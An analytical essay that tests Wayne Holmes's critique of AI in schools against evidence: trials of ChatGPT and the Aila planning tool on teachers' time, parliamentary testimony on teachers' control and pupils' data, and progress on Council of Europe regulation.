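The case for explicit instruction doesn't justify a product that sets a stream of multiple-choice questions with no explanation, because that isn't explicit instruction. There is also some evidence against protecting pupils from failure. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies in 2021 and found that students who attempted problems before being taught scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who were taught first. The results tended to be reversed for children of roughly seven to eleven. A tutor that never lets a sixteen-year-old struggle may therefore be holding him back, while Amina, at ten, may well do better with the explanation first.

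### Tutors that ask questions

A generative AI tutor that questions pupils looks very different from Skinner's machine. Suppose Amina adds 1/2 and 1/3 by converting them to twelfths and gets 10/12. A simple program that expects 5/6 might mark her wrong. A generative tutor can recognise that she is right, ask her to explain why she chose twelfths, and let her work out whether a smaller denominator would work.

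But Skinner's programs also used hints and prompts, and he compared the machine to a private tutor. If every question leads Amina towards an answer the developers have already chosen, she is still taking small, safe steps along a path they set. A tutor that asks questions avoids the charge of behaviourism only if Amina's replies can change the direction of the lesson, and even then it may do nothing for socialisation.

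Generative AI also raises a worry that Skinner's box did not, which is that pupils will rely on it too much. In his 2026 interview with the European Commission, Holmes was most wary of uses that encourage this in core learning tasks, because of the long-term effects on pupils' habits and confidence. He wants students to recognise when a tool is "simulating" certainty, and he fears that generative AI may affect how they value their own ideas. *Tools or crutches* (Balzan, Angeli and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats learners' ability to think and act independently as a central question about generative AI.

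Unlike a light on a wooden box, a chatbot sounds as if it understands fractions. Since current models are usually right about school maths, Amina has good reason to trust it on 10/12. But she may stop checking her own work, or extend the same trust to questions about history or politics on which reasonable people disagree. Asking pupils questions should reduce this risk, but only for those who answer, and many in Tennessee did not. Pupils who dislike the questions can usually open an ordinary chatbot instead.

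Skinner foresaw part of the problem in 1958, when he wrote that all good teachers must "wean" their students and that the last stages of a program should leave the student able to manage without the machine. Developers of generative tutors could do the same by gradually withdrawing hints and then setting work that pupils must complete alone.

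## Do companies gain control at teachers' expense?

Holmes thinks AI products take decisions away from teachers as well as pupils. He writes that all too often the teacher switches on the technology, keeps order and deals with faults, while the company behind it decides what pupils should learn, in what order and how. He expects schools to hand over marking, then professional judgements such as assessment, and to end up treating teachers as service providers.

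Suppose Amina's teacher, Ms Osei, notices that half the class is making Amina's mistake with fractions. She wants everyone to stop and discuss it using strips of paper, but the software has assigned each child a different task, and some have moved on to decimals. If she can pause the program, see why each child was given a particular task and change the order, she is using it much as she would use a textbook. If she can't, or if pausing it spoils the progress figures that her head teacher checks, the company has in effect planned her lesson.

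Teachers never decided everything, though. Governments set the curriculum, and a school department usually has a scheme of work with objectives for each lesson. A company is therefore more likely to take over the order and method of teaching than the content. But order and method are most of what a teacher has left to decide, so Holmes is right to care about them.

He presents this as an observation, without saying how many classrooms it describes. Neil Selwyn, a professor at Monash University in Melbourne who has studied education technology since 1995, gave it some support at a hearing on 7 July 2026 for the House of Commons Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026). He said the promise is that pupils spend an hour or two with an AI tutor while the teacher concentrates on those who need help, but that in practice teachers are kept busy keeping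 the system running, like staff rushing around a supermarket's automated tills, and supplying information the software lacks about each child. Selwyn gave no figures either. But in his account the company doesn't need to give orders, because its product takes up the time the teacher would have spent teaching.

Holmes also predicts that all this will probably devalue teaching as a profession. He cites no evidence for this, such as signs that schools relying heavily on AI pay teachers less or employ fewer qualified ones.

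### Profit and democratic control

Holmes warns that commercial control can make education exclusive, inaccessible and unaccountable to the public, but he gives no example of a school system where this has happened.

Evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee supports a better argument, that even a company that is honest about its products can build them for the pupils who bring in the most money. Selwyn said that technology for pupils with special needs attracts little investment because it isn't very profitable. John Roberts, interim chief executive of Oak National Academy, a public body that gives teachers free curriculum materials, agreed that such tools are not always commercially viable.

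Companies can reply that they pay for development, support and national reach that universities cannot match. Holmes and his co-authors made much the same point in 2016, when they called their own field a cottage industry. But governments can pay for these things too. Oak built an AI lesson-planning assistant called Aila, and Roberts said that 60,000 teachers in England had used it.

The largest technology firms may not need to sell anything to a school for their products to be used there. Samson and Pothong (2025), in *A learning curve?*, a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Foundation, found that AI use in British schools was mainly teachers and pupils informally using general products such as ChatGPT. In those cases, nobody makes a purchasing decision, so nobody has the chance to ask for evidence before buying.

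Schools get little help when they buy products. Official support for procurement covered only administrative technology, and Samson and Pothong concluded that schools were "overly reliant on marketing materials and hype" in choosing products for teaching. They worked from documents and did not survey head teachers, so their work is better evidence that guidance is missing than of how heads choose. They also couldn't always tell whether a product contained AI, which suggests that a busy deputy head would struggle to tell too.

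Once a school depends on a product, it is harder to stop using it. Selwyn pointed out that when the Canvas learning platform went down in April 2026, some teaching in higher education could not continue. Kester Brewin, a former teacher who appeared on the committee's first panel, warned that the price of AI could rise suddenly, as oil prices can, and that poorer schools would have to cut back first. That hasn't happened yet, but a school could reasonably ask for a fixed price before it rearranges its timetable around an AI tutor.

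Holmes's claim about a lack of democratic control looks less convincing in rich countries than it did in 2023, because public authorities there can evidently still restrict technology in schools. Selwyn told the committee that Los Angeles, which once gave every student an iPad, now limits even high-school students to an hour and a half of screen time a day, and that Norway has announced a near-ban on AI for children up to 13. Holmes worries more about developing countries, where Western or Chinese organisations often drive the adoption of AI and may bring products that favour their own languages and cultures. He calls this neo-colonialism and suggests that local communities should lead the design. His case is plausible, since he found very few products from low-income countries, but he doesn't measure the harm.

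### What happens to pupils' data?

An adaptive tutor has to keep pupils' answers to estimate whether they understand a topic such as common denominators. The dispute is about what else companies collect and what they do with the data.

Holmes cites a 2022 Human Rights Watch investigation of 164 edtech products from 46 countries. It concluded that 89% of them seemed to handle data in ways that endangered or violated children's rights. These products monitored children or could do so, mostly in secret, and many recorded where the children were, what they did in class and who their friends and family were.

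The figure includes products that could have monitored children as well as those that did, so it does not measure the share that misused data. The investigators examined products that governments had endorsed for online learning during the Covid-19 pandemic, so their result may not apply to AI tutors today. Still, official endorsement gave children alarmingly little protection.

His second source is the Digital Futures Commission, which studied Google Classroom and ClassDojo in British schools. It found that Google collected "unknown quantities and types of personal data" from children during their learning and used it commercially. This is evidence about edtech generally, since neither product is an AI tutor. Holmes is justified in saying that companies in this market have collected far more data than teaching requires. He also raises the risk of AI companies making money from what they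 learn about pupils through their systems.

Universities want student data too. Holmes reports that many use AI to monitor students' movements around campus, what they download and what they buy in the cafeteria. A strict rule against selling data would not stop this, because the universities do the monitoring themselves.

### Does AI save teachers time?

Holmes's most testable claim is that AI is unlikely to save teachers much time. He thinks it will only shift their work to trying one prompt after another and rewriting the output. He adds that Skinner made the same empty promise "almost a hundred years ago", although Skinner's machines date from the 1950s.

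Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, tested the claim for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools. They recruited 259 science teachers from 68 secondary schools and randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, for ten weeks in 2024. They asked teachers in the other schools not to use any generative AI. All the teachers recorded each week how long they spent preparing science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13.

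In the last five weeks, after the teachers had had time to learn the tool, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the comparison group's 81.5.

This saving should already account for time spent checking and correcting. In their study plan for the trial, Roy, Aston and colleagues defined preparation as everything teachers do outside class to get lessons ready, including at weekends and in the evenings, so it covers prompting ChatGPT and rewriting its answers. But the diary excluded teaching, marking and administration, so it would not include time lost when a teacher missed an error and had to sort it out in front of the class.

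A newer trial tested Aila with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools in autumn 2025. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, teachers encouraged to use Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the comparison group's three hours and 19 minutes. The comparison teachers could use other AI tools, which makes this a harder test than the ChatGPT trial.

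Three months before these results came out, Roberts told MPs that Aila was saving teachers around three hours a week, citing Oak's own evidence. The comparison group spent little more than three hours on preparation in total. Even if the 81% of the Aila group who tried the tool accounted for the whole measured saving, they would have saved only about an hour each. Holmes is right that schools should not rely on a supplier's own figures, but this supplier was a public body with nothing to sell.

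The 49-minute figure is also odd. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used the tool for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, yet their preparation time was 24% lower. For Aila to explain the whole difference, those lessons would normally have to take more than three times as long as average to prepare, even if Aila cut that time to nothing. This is possible, since Aila is meant for planning from scratch, which teachers don't often need to do. But the teachers timed themselves and knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may reflect their expectations.

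The researchers also asked both groups not to look for new material on Oak's website. A teacher who can download a finished lesson for free may save less time by using Aila. However, the EEF gave both trials a high rating for the security of their findings, and the teachers who used Aila most saved the most time.

Holmes was therefore wrong that coaxing and correcting the tool would use up the time it saved on lesson planning. He has a better case on working hours. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reported a YouGov survey of 1,033 teachers for BETT, an education technology trade show. Half said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had given them more work. David Monis-Weston, a former maths and physics teacher who now works on AI for a non-profit, gave MPs the likely explanation: teachers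 always go home with a long list of jobs still to do, and would even if planning took half as long.

Some of the work does move, but that can be good. If Ms Osei saves 25 minutes on writing a quiz and spends them helping Amina, Amina benefits even though Ms Osei works as long as before. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers typically reported using the time they saved for other planning or teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload.

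### Do teachers lose skill or gain choice?

Saving teachers time is no benefit if their lessons get worse. Neither trial found that they did, but the evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on time. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, acknowledge that they received fewer lesson resources than they had hoped for and that teachers probably sent in their favourites. The researchers considered measuring what pupils learned, but calculated that they would need 156 schools, and only about a third of a standard science test would have covered that term's topics.

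Teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time with ChatGPT, but they will also find it hardest to spot a mistake. Monis-Weston worried that shortcuts in planning and marking would remove the thinking that prepares a teacher for the next lesson. Selwyn said that many experienced teachers feared for new colleagues who had never worked without AI, and he suggested that trainees should learn to teach without it first. This account of how teachers might lose skill is more persuasive than Holmes's, because tired teachers may gladly give up decisions without any company taking them away.

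So far, teachers seem to be choosing quite freely. Use of both tools declined over the ten weeks, and fewer than one in five of the Aila group thought it had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching. Others found that AI gave them more options. Some science teachers used ChatGPT to simplify a text for weaker readers or to write extra questions on a topic a class had found difficult, and 42% of those who answered the survey agreed that it had helped them tailor their teaching. These uses are reasonable answers to Holmes's question in 2023 about where the applications were that help teachers do what they want to do.

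### Two expert views

Rose Luckin, Holmes's lead co-author on the optimistic 2016 report, appeared beside Selwyn before the House of Commons Education Committee. She told MPs that workload was the wrong question to focus on, and that she was more excited by the chance for teachers to understand their students better and do things they could not do before. Luckin now runs a consultancy that advises educators on AI, so she has a commercial interest in its adoption, but she also described its limits. She distinguished older tutoring systems, which have decades of research behind them, from chatbots, which have a much looser evidence base, and said that even the best tool would disappoint unless schools trained people to use it. For most of her academic career she had believed that AI would break down barriers for disadvantaged pupils, but she admitted that "it is not rolling out that way at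 the moment".

Selwyn treats AI as a labour issue and is concerned that employers will use it to sideline teachers, make their jobs less skilled and monitor their performance. In his current research in Australia, a noisy minority of teachers have found clever ways to save time, while most put a huge amount of work into making the output fit their classes. The English trials are better evidence of the average time saved because they compared randomly assigned groups, but Selwyn's research helps explain why use of the tools declined.

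Selwyn thinks classrooms vary in so many ways that nobody will ever show that adding a technology to a whole school system raises results. If he is right, a school that insisted on independent evidence at scale would never buy any technology, and Holmes's test would amount to the ban he says he doesn't want. But Selwyn is too pessimistic about narrower claims. Researchers used ten weeks of teachers' diaries to find out whether Aila saved planning time, and the answer was useful.

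### Holmes's remedies

Holmes wants teachers and their unions to demand independent evidence that a product works and is safe, but such evidence is expensive. The EEF's grant for the Aila project was £433,589, which Google or Microsoft could easily afford and a small company could not. A rule that made suppliers pay for their own trials would favour the firms whose power worries Holmes most, so public bodies or charities need to fund much of the testing.

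In January 2025 the British government appointed the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, to set up an EdTech Evidence Board for England. The board is meant to assess the evidence for products so that schools can be more confident about which ones work. This could make schools less dependent on marketing, but somebody still has to produce the evidence the board reviews.

His second remedy is to give teachers a say in design and purchasing. They should define the problem a tool is supposed to solve, help choose it, and understand its recommendations well enough to overrule them. Ms Osei, for example, could stop the software and get out the paper strips. Involving teachers in this way would cost much less than a large trial, but they need training to do it well, and many in the YouGov survey had received none from their schools.

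Teachers' unions exist to protect their members' jobs and conditions, and a federation of them commissioned Holmes's report. A union might oppose software that would help pupils in a school with no specialist maths teacher. Holmes partly allows for this by including students, parents and community members in the decisions, but he ends by saying that teachers should make the key ones. He doesn't explain what should happen when teachers and parents disagree.

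He also wants schools to teach AI literacy that covers how AI affects people and their rights as well as how it works. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, moved in this direction in September 2026, when it adopted a recommendation on AI literacy. The recommendation emphasises what it calls the human dimension, including dignity, privacy and autonomy. Holmes used the same term in 2023. The recommendation also calls for continuing training for teachers, but it does not bind governments.

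Binding rules are much further off. In 2022 Holmes and four colleagues examined AI in education for the Council of Europe in terms of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A later Council of Europe policy brief, *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education*, stated that most AI systems used in education "are untested at scale" and concluded that a binding international framework would be the most effective response. Holmes had helped to start this work, so the brief's agreement with him is not independent support for his view of the evidence.

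As of early December 2026, there is no such law. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require only a proposal for developing a draft, due on 31 December 2026. The committee has fifteen government representatives and meets for four days a year. By the same date, it must also deliver a European framework for evaluating edtech, which may be more immediately useful to head teachers. Its draft guidelines on pupils' data are due by the end of 2027. If governments agree on a treaty, it will bind only the countries that ratify it. In the meantime, schools will have to write their own limits into contracts on what data a company may collect and what it may charge.
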